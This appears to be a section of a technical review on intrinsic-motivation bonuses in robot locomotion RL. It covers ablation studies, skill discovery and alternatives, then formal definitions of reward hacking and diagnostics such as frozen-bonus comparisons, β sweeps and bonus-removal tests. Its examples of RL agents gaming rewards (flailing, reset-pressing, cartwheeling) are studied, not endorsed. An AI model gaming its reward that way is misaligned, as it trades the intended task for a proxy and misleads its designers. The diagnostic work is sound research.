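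Most of the faster learning came from changes other than the bonuses. PPO needed an average of 1,303 steps, in the paper's units, to reach a target return, and the complete method needed 854. When Gong and colleagues removed all three bonuses and kept everything else, the average rose only to 890, so the bonuses account for about 37 of the 449 steps saved. Removing only the adjustment of the policy's randomness raised the average by about 213 steps.

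The bonuses had a larger effect on torque, which was 20% lower on average with them than without them. Gong and colleagues suggest that the bonuses discourage unnecessarily strong actions, but none of the three formulas penalises torque, so the mechanism is unclear. The researchers removed the bonuses together, so the result also doesn't show which of them reduced torque.

Other details make these results less reliable. The paper reports that the complete method reduces torque relative to PPO by 15.8% in one comparison and 32.8% in another. It describes a weight on randomness that falls as the robot learns, but in the printed formula that weight rises with the return. Its standard deviations measure variation across terrains, not across training runs.

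### Exploring whole skills

A robot facing a gap needs to attempt a whole jump, and a bonus for slightly unfamiliar postures may not lead it to do so. Rho, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Skill Discovery as Exploration for Learning Agile Locomotion*, use a different kind of intrinsic reward, which encourages the robot to learn several distinct behaviours. In each episode the policy receives a random number z, which stands for a skill. A network φ turns the state into another number, and the diversity bonus is

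b = z × [φ(s′) − φ(s)]

If a movement raises φ from 0.2 to 0.5, the robot receives a reward of 0.3 when z is 1 and −0.3 when z is −1. When φ depends on body height, some skills can produce high jumps and others a crouch. A robot that has to get under an obstacle can then discover crouching without a reward for being low.

Rho and colleagues trained a simulated Unitree A1, a commercial four-legged robot, to leap across a 48-centimetre gap, climb a 25-centimetre platform and crawl through a 29-centimetre space. The task reward mainly encouraged forward speed and added 2 for each step the robot stayed alive. A robot that stopped in front of an obstacle would still get the 2 and lose only 1 for every metre per second it fell short of its target speed, so stopping could easily be a local optimum.

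The bonus weight adjusts automatically, using the method Zheng and colleagues used to learn a whole bonus. It rises when the task reward and the curiosity bonus push the policy in the same direction and falls when they conflict. On the leaping task, the weight started at 10 and gradually fell. The adaptive weight did better than fixed weights of 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10, with three runs of each.

In the main comparison of five runs per method, the robot learned all three tasks with the diversity bonus and did worse with the task reward alone. The diversity bonus alone didn't produce useful behaviour. RND also did worse, although it had the same restricted inputs, which were forward speed for leaping and body height for climbing and crawling. Rho and colleagues think that RND leads the robot to nearby unfamiliar states, while separate skills can take it to entirely different ones.

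In a harder test, the robot had to run at a wall, kick off it and land. The task reward specified a path for the robot's body but not its orientation. Without the bonus, the robot crashed into the wall on its back and scored about 5. When the bonus depended on the body's orientation, the robot completed the manoeuvre and scored 9.5. The designers had to know that the bonus should depend on orientation, but they didn't have to specify the sequence of rotations.

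Some of the diversity remained after training. When the skill was chosen at random, the final policy succeeded in 97% of leaping trials, but only 65% of climbing trials and 60% of crawling trials. A designer could select a successful skill before using the robot. On hardware, the A1 leapt 46 centimetres, climbed the 25-centimetre platform and crawled under a 27-centimetre obstacle, while a motion-capture system supplied its position and speed.

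### Other ways to find a gait

Practitioners can use several other methods instead of a curiosity bonus, and they often use them alongside one. EVAL-03's task reward has 20 terms, including penalties for jerky movements and for bringing the feet or knees too close together. Its designers also trained it on terrain with ten levels of difficulty. These measures require knowledge of the robot and the task, but a designer can see exactly what each one encourages.

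Dense rewards are a strong alternative when the path to success is simple. In the door experiments, they worked in all ten runs on push doors, while the curiosity bonus at its best weight worked in seven. The dense rewards failed on pull doors and packages, though Schwarke and colleagues describe their dense reward as naive and about as complex as their own method. A carefully tuned version might have done better, but it would have required the engineering work that the bonus is meant to avoid.

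Parallel simulation reduces the need for sample efficiency. According to the *RSL-RL* paper, robots can learn to walk in a few minutes when a graphics card simulates thousands of them at once. The EVAL-03 training settings imply about 2 billion simulated steps for the main stage, or more than seven months of walking by a single robot. That is roughly 500 times the 4 million steps in the longest runs Zhang and colleagues made with IEM-PPO, so a bonus that saves a few million steps matters little in this setting.

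But more simulation doesn't always get a robot out of a local optimum. In *WARL*, Yoneda, Kawaharazuka and Okada (2026) trained four-legged robots to cross a hurdle half a metre high. Plain PPO still had a low success rate after nearly a billion simulated steps. A robot moving its joints at random stayed within about a metre of its starting point over ten seconds, so it seldom got far enough to learn how to cross.

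They solved this by letting the policy push and twist the simulated robot's body directly, with a force of up to 1,000 newtons, more than five times the weight of one of the robots. Within about 100 training iterations, the policy crossed the hurdle in nearly every attempt. A curriculum gradually removed the extra force, and after about 2,000 iterations the robot could cross using only its joints. The same reward and settings also worked for jumping onto a ledge and leaping a gap.

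This approach also affected which solution the robot found. On a course with two small footholds in a 1.4-metre gap, the robot learned to jump the whole gap instead of using the footholds. The final policy no longer used the extra force, but early training had favoured a movement that the force made easy. Yoneda and colleagues tested the trained policies in a second simulator, not on a real robot, and did not compare their method with a curiosity bonus.

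Demonstrations can provide more specific guidance. *Guided Reinforcement Learning for Robust Multi-Contact Loco-Manipulation* (2024) trained legged robots to open doors and dishwashers from examples of whole-body movement. Without the examples' joint positions, the policy still pushed a door open in 97% of simulated trials, but it failed every time at pulling a door and at opening or closing a dishwasher. Demonstrations are therefore worth producing mainly when the robot has to coordinate its whole body. A bonus doesn't require them but may take several training runs to find a solution.

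### How well the studies isolate the bonus

| Study | Test of the bonus | What ran on a real robot |
|---|---|---|
| Schwarke and colleagues | Ten runs per task with and without it | Push doors and packages |
| Katayama and colleagues | Difference described but not measured | Walking and descending steps |
| Huang and colleagues | Same method with and without it | Walking and running |
| Gong and colleagues | Three bonuses removed together | Nothing |
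| Rho and colleagues | Five runs with and without it, and four fixed weights | Leaping, climbing and crawling |

All the tests in the table used simulated robots. The hardware trials show that policies trained with a bonus can work outside the simulator, but their success also depends on the simulation's accuracy. *A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots* (2026) describes a learned policy that took a four-legged robot through a real door in 38 of 40 attempts. In both failures, the robot opened the door but got stuck on parts of the doorway that the simulation had left out, so better exploration in the simulator could not have helped.

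Rho and colleagues report the clearest case of harm. Too much sensor noise made training with the diversity bonus unstable, because the noise hid the differences between states that the bonus depends on. Designers often add such noise to prepare a policy for a real robot. Rho and colleagues therefore trained with little noise until the robot had learned the task, then added more during a further 5,000 training steps.

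The door study has weaker evidence of harm. On the package task, the number of successful runs fell from eight to six to four as the bonus weight rose from 100 to 300. An excessive bonus would cause such a decline, but chance alone would produce a gap as large as eight to four about one time in six. The other three studies don't report that their bonuses made the robot worse at its task. But in all five studies, the bonus is part of a method the researchers recommend, and researchers who tried one without success would have had less reason to publish.

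## How to tell whether an agent is pursuing the bonus

Suppose a HalfCheetah trained with a curiosity bonus ends up with a task return of 1,500, while the same algorithm reaches 4,800 without the bonus. One might conclude that the robot has learned to pursue novelty instead of speed. But the low score has at least four possible explanations:

1. Some other behaviour earns more combined reward than running, and the robot has found it. The Mountain Car agent that avoided its goal to keep collecting a distance reward is an example.
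2. Running earns more combined reward, but the algorithm has failed to learn it.
3. The robot is still exploring and would learn to run if training continued.
4. The bonus changes faster than the value estimates can follow, so the policy updates push in the wrong direction.

The right remedy depends on the cause. Lowering β reduces a conflict between the two rewards, but it can also slow learning in a robot that hasn't finished exploring. Longer training helps such a robot but won't resolve a lasting conflict. If the problem is inaccurate value estimates, estimating the two rewards separately might be enough.

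Watching the robot isn't enough to tell whether it is pursuing the bonus, because strange behaviour can earn a high task reward. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) mentions a HalfCheetah that learned to cartwheel and performed so far above earlier results that it broke the simulator.

### A formal definition of reward hacking

Skalse and colleagues define when one reward is an unsafe stand-in for another. Let J₁(π) and J₂(π) be the expected returns of a policy π under two rewards. The two rewards are hackable if there are policies π and π′ for which

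J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

Moving from π′ to π raises one return and lowers the other. Suppose a household robot should clean three equally important rooms, but its reward only counts the attic. It gets more reward for cleaning the attic than for cleaning the other two rooms, although cleaning those two is worth twice as much. Similarly, when β is above 1, switching from walking to flailing raises the combined return, J₂, and lowers the task return, J₁.

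The definition is very strict. If policies can choose their actions at random, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or if one of them gives every policy the same return. Potential-based shaping meets this definition because it changes every policy's return by the same amount. An ordinary bonus generally doesn't, however small β is, because it reverses the ranking of some pair of gaits with nearly equal task rewards. For example, at β = 0.2, a gait with a task reward of 1.00 and a bonus of 0.1 earns 1.02 per step, while a slightly slower one with a task reward of 0.99 and a bonus of 0.2 earns 1.03.

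Hackability is therefore a poor diagnosis on its own. Skalse and colleagues suggest a looser version that ignores reversals if they lower true return by less than some amount ε. With a small bonus, any such reversal lowers discounted task return by at most 100β, the limit given earlier. The theorem also assumes finitely many states and fixed rewards, so for a robot with a changing bonus it is at best a guide to one moment in training.

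Under the test in *Correlated Proxies* (2024), a reward is hackable if the best policy for that reward earns less true reward than some base policy. In its example, a traffic system maximises average speed by having autonomous cars block the on-ramps to a highway, and so does worse on true reward than ordinary human driving. For a curious robot, a natural base policy is one trained on the task reward alone.

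Both definitions compare rewards, so they cover only the first explanation, in which the combined reward favours other behaviour. The other three explanations concern the learning process. Skalse and colleagues also stress that a hackable reward doesn't guarantee hacking.

### An agent that failed although success paid more

*Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026) reports a failure caused by the learner. The experiments trained PPO on DoorKey, a grid world with a key and a locked door, and added a homeostatic reward, which pays the agent for relieving internal needs. The three needs each start at 0.5 and grow over time. The agent relieves them by seeing new views, picking up an object, and opening or closing the door. The total drive is the sum of the squared needs, and the reward at each step is the amount by which the drive falls. An episode starts with a drive of 3 × 0.5² = 0.75, so the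 agent can't collect more than 0.75 from this reward per episode.

Metoyer then gave the agent an action that reset all three needs to zero. With this action, PPO solved DoorKey in 2 of 80 runs, compared with 71 of 80 without it. In a second grid world, successful runs fell from 20 out of 20 to none.

Solving the task would have earned the agents more of the reward they trained on, which counts against the obvious reading that they chose easy relief over the task. An agent could press the reset on its first step for 0.75 and then walk to the goal, typically in 17 steps, for a further task reward of almost 0.98 before discounting. On 200 sampled layouts, the best solutions Metoyer found earned at least 1.46 after discounting, compared with about 0.7 for the trained agents.

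The agents had not learned to press the reset as often as possible either. Their choices were close to random: they pressed it on between 6% and 27% of steps, depending on the settings, compared with 14% expected by chance. They usually found the goal early, after a median of about 27,000 training steps, but of the 77 runs that found it and later failed, only 7 had partly learned to reach it. Metoyer suggests that a random policy already collects nearly all the available relief, and that these frequent rewards obscure the rare reward for reaching the goal. The experiments did not test this explanation.

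Some agents without the reset looked even more like reward hackers. When the needs grew quickly, many agents kept picking up and dropping the key, which made up about half of their actions. But this behaviour lost them reward because the other two needs kept growing. In one group, the average discounted return was −0.94, while solving the task would have earned at least 0.97.

These results come from a single-author preprint about grid worlds, and the reward was homeostatic, not a curiosity bonus for a walking robot. All runs used nearly the same PPO settings. Metoyer compared the returns after the experiments had finished, and the comparison assumes an agent that sees the whole grid, while the trained agents saw only part of it. Still, the gap between 71 and 2 solved runs is too large to be plausibly due to chance, and Metoyer reports the 9 of 23 hypotheses that the results did not support.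 The experiments show that an agent can fail at a task while collecting plenty of intrinsic reward, even though that reward gives it no incentive to fail.

### How bonuses changed behaviour in MiniGrid

In *Minding Motivation*, Villalobos-Arias, Forbes and colleagues (2025) measured behaviour more directly in MiniGrid, the collection of grid worlds that includes DoorKey. They compared PPO without a bonus to PPO with a count-based bonus, ICM, or a bonus for random action choices, which they call Max Entropy. They chose tasks that PPO can often learn without a bonus so that they would have normal behaviour to compare with. They ran each combination of task and method ten times.

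After training, they ran each policy for 5,000 steps and recorded the share of time it spent on each square. The policy divergence is the sum of the absolute differences between these shares and those of the agent without a bonus. It is 0 if the shares are identical and 2 if the two agents never visit the same square. For example, if we measured time per room instead of per square, and one agent spent 80% of its time in the left room and 20% in the right while another spent 30% and 70%, the divergence would be 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.

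| Task | ICM | Count-based | Max Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey | 0.31 | 0.40 | 0.43 |
| Empty room | 0.27 | 0.42 | 0.77 |
| Four rooms | 0.76 | 0.62 | 0.84 |
| Two coloured doors | 0.77 | 0.50 | 0.99 |

A large divergence sometimes accompanied better performance. In the empty room, Max Entropy agents differed most from the baseline, but they followed an almost perfect route while the baseline often took a longer one. When the agent had to open two coloured doors in the right order, PPO failed in two of ten runs without a bonus and in none with counts or ICM. The results in the four connected rooms fit the distraction explanation better. All three bonuses lowered the average task reward there, and maps of the agents' positions showed too much exploration inside rooms, especially with Max Entropy and ICM.

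Some of the larger differences are hard to attribute to incentives because the bonus weights are so small. On the task with coloured doors, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues used a weight of one millionth for both Max Entropy and ICM. With six possible actions and γ = 0.99, the Max Entropy bonus could add at most about 0.0002 to the discounted return, while success is worth nearly 1. At that weight, a conflict between rewards can hardly explain a divergence of 0.99. Ordinary variation between runs could explain it, as could a learning algorithm that magnifies tiny rewards when the task reward is absent. The comparison does not include the divergence between two separate groups of agents trained without a bonus, which would be a useful baseline.

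The researchers also tested GRM, the repayment method that in theory leaves the best policies unchanged. Adding it to the count-based bonus in the empty room increased the divergence from 0.42 to 0.79. This doesn't contradict the theory, because the agents may not have reached the best policy when training stopped. The paper gives inconsistent figures for the length of training, but its settings imply about 2 million steps per run.

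### What a good gait would earn

The calculation that was so revealing in Metoyer's experiments also works on a robot. A designer needs a policy that already runs well, perhaps from training without a bonus. Both policies should start from the same positions, and the same frozen copy of the curiosity bonus should score them:

| Policy | Task return | Weighted bonus | Combined return |
|---|---|---|---|
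| Reference runner | 4,800 | 100 | 4,900 |
| Curious robot, case A | 1,500 | 900 | 2,400 |
| Curious robot, case B | 1,500 | 4,000 | 5,500 |

In case A, running would earn the robot twice as much combined reward, so a preference for the bonus can't explain its low score. The designer should look for a fault in the learning process or allow more training. In case B, the robot's behaviour earns more combined reward than the reference gait, so a better optimiser alone would not fix the problem.

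One good gait with a higher combined return than the robot's shows that the robot has not found the best policy. A lower return for the reference gait does not prove that the robot's policy is the best, because another gait might still earn more.

If the bonus can't be negative, the runner's combined return is at least its task return of 4,800, so any curious robot with a combined return below 4,800 is earning less than it could. This shortcut doesn't work for surprisal or for bonuses with their average subtracted, since both can be negative.

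The reference gait may also earn a large bonus only because it is new to the curious robot's predictor, so the designer should score it again after the predictor has trained on it. The designer should compute returns with the discount factor used in training, because a gait with a higher total reward over 1,000 steps can have a lower discounted return if its rewards come late.

### Separate curves and a sweep of β

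The next step is to plot the task return and the bonus separately throughout training. In reward hacking, the combined return typically keeps rising while the task return falls. If both the task return and the bonus are low and flat, the robot isn't succeeding at either. If the task return is still climbing, training may have stopped too early. Large swings in task return, together with value estimates far from the actual returns, suggest unstable learning.

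The bonus may fall because the robot has turned to the task, or because it keeps repeating a useless movement that the predictor has learned. Normalisation can hide the fall in either case, so the plot should include the bonus before normalisation. The robot's behaviour also needs measuring. In *The impact of intrinsic rewards on exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, Kayal, Pignatelli and Toni (2025) recorded how much of a grid world the agents covered, how random their policies were and when they found the reward. For a robot, the equivalent of coverage is the range of heights, tilts, speeds and foot contacts it has tried.

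Another check is to train robots at several values of β, including zero. If the bonus were fixed and each robot learned the best policy for its β, raising β would never reduce the bonus earned or increase the task reward. A sharp fall in task return at some value of β, with a corresponding rise in the bonus, therefore suggests that a different behaviour now earns more total reward, as flailing did above β = 1.

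Suppose instead that the robot trained at β = 2 earns less of both rewards than the one trained at β = 0.5. Its policy is then worse for every possible β, so trading one reward for the other can't explain the result. The comparison is fair only if both robots are scored with the same frozen bonus. Otherwise, one might earn a smaller bonus only because its predictor has learned more.

The sweep should also vary how quickly β decays. *Decoupled Reinforcement Learning to Stabilise Intrinsically-Motivated Exploration* (2021) tests whether curious agents are sensitive to the scale of the bonus and its rate of decay. A robot might fail with a constant β but succeed if β starts at the same value and then decays.

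Another option is to penalise the suspicious behaviour. Metoyer subtracted a penalty each time the agent pressed the reset. PPO solved 3 of 20 runs with a penalty of 0.01 and all 20 with a penalty of 0.1. The best policy on a smaller, simplified grid had been calculated to stop pressing above a penalty of about 0.011, so the agents' behaviour changed in roughly the right range. For a robot, the designer could penalise rapid torso rotation and check whether flailing stops near the point where the penalty outweighs the bonus it earns.

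*Doing the right thing for the right reason* (2023), which uses increasing penalties to study why agents help others, warns that an agent may ignore penalties in general. A robot that keeps flailing however large the penalty may not have learned to respond to penalties at all. Penalizing a second, unrelated movement would help show whether this is the case.

### Switching off the bonus and continuing

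The designer can also save a partly trained robot and continue training two copies, one with the bonus and one without. The designer needs the copy with the bonus for comparison, because a robot that improves after the bonus is removed might have improved anyway.

| Task return with the bonus | Task return without it | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| stays low | rises | the bonus favoured other behaviour or disrupted learning |
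| rises | rises equally | the robot needed more training |
| rises | stays low | the robot still needed the bonus to explore |
| stays low | stays low | something else is preventing learning, or the robot is stuck in a poor gait |
| stays the same | falls | the bonus was supporting useful behaviour, perhaps by rewarding survival |

The first row could mean that the bonus favoured flailing or that changes in the bonus disrupted learning. The value network's predictions of the robot's return may be quite accurate in the first case but should be poor in the second. Freezing the predictor while keeping the bonus also helps to separate the two, because it makes the bonus a fixed reward. A robot whose value estimates could not keep up with the changing bonus should then start to learn. A robot that was flailing for the bonus should continue to flail, because its bonus can no longer fade.

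After the bonus is removed, a single value network's estimates will still include it for a while, and a good policy may get worse before they adjust. With separate value estimates for the task and the bonus, the designer can drop the bonus estimate at once. With SAC, the designer needs to recalculate the stored rewards without the bonus and may need to adjust a fixed temperature.

Comparing the states that robots visit can then show what changed. The grid-world measure of divergence works on a robot if the designer divides a few quantities, such as torso height and forward speed, into ranges and records how much time the robot spends in each. Comparing two groups of robots trained without a bonus shows how much variation is normal. Suppose those groups differ by 0.3, the robot trained with the bonus differs from both by 0.9, and it spends most of its extra time in postures with a high bonus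 and little task reward. That would be evidence that the bonus conflicts with the task reward. If its visits resembled those of a robot moving at random, that would suggest it had failed to learn.

The designer can also test whether the bonus is temporary by holding the policy fixed and continuing to train the predictor on the movements the policy produces. If the bonus disappears, the movements earned it only because they were new to the predictor. If it levels off well above zero, the bonus may keep rewarding those movements, as with the noisy TV.

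### Behaviour after the bonus is gone

After training, a policy receives no reward and its network no longer changes. Most policies for the standard robots also have no memory. They choose each action from the current observation, which doesn't record how often the robot has been in that posture, so they can't seek out what is new to them. They can still produce movements that earned a bonus during training, such as waving an arm or, more usefully, lifting the feet.

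A policy with memory might learn to recognise what it has already seen in an episode and head for something else, even after the bonus is gone. An agent that can observe its own internal reward variables could also keep acting on them. Metoyer's agents, for example, received their current needs as an input.

Goal misgeneralisation is the general term for a learned goal that persists where it is no longer useful. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) summarises a 2022 definition with two conditions: pursuing a goal explains the policy's behaviour better than having no goal, and the policy earns little true reward. The second condition has no precise threshold, but a robot that waves an arm while running at full speed would not meet it.

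The closest evidence comes from the maps made by Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, because they ran the finished policies with fixed weights. Agents trained with the count-based bonus still took unnecessary detours. But their reward included the bonus until the last training step, so the maps show how the policies behave right after training, not whether further training on the task would remove the detours. The researchers expect that a count-based agent would eventually behave like one trained without a bonus, because its bonus shrinks.

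Experiments that do change the reward during training have mixed results. In the *Montezuma's Revenge* test described earlier, the score collapsed as the bonus faded, so that agent lost useful behaviour. Kayal and colleagues trained agents on a bonus for distinct skills, then used the resulting networks to start a second phase of training. They found that learning diverse skills did not help exploration in MiniGrid. Neither experiment measured whether an agent kept visiting unfamiliar states for their own sake.

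How long a habit lasts probably depends on how much it reduces the task reward. On Humanoid, an unnecessary arm torque of 0.2 reduces the reward by 0.1 × 0.2² = 0.004 per step, while staying upright earns 5. If the movement doesn't affect balance or speed, training may take a long time to remove it because the penalty is so small. A habit that makes the robot fall would lose much more reward and should disappear sooner.

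No published study appears to have removed the bonus from a walking robot's training, continued with the task reward alone, and tracked how the robot moved. Such a test would also need comparison robots given the same total amount of training but never a bonus. If both groups ended up with similar gaits, the bonus would have affected only how they learned. If their gaits differed but earned the same task return, the bonus would have selected one of several equally good gaits. If the gaits still differed and the bonus-trained robots earned a lower task return, those robots would be stuck with what the bonus had taught them, even after it was removed.
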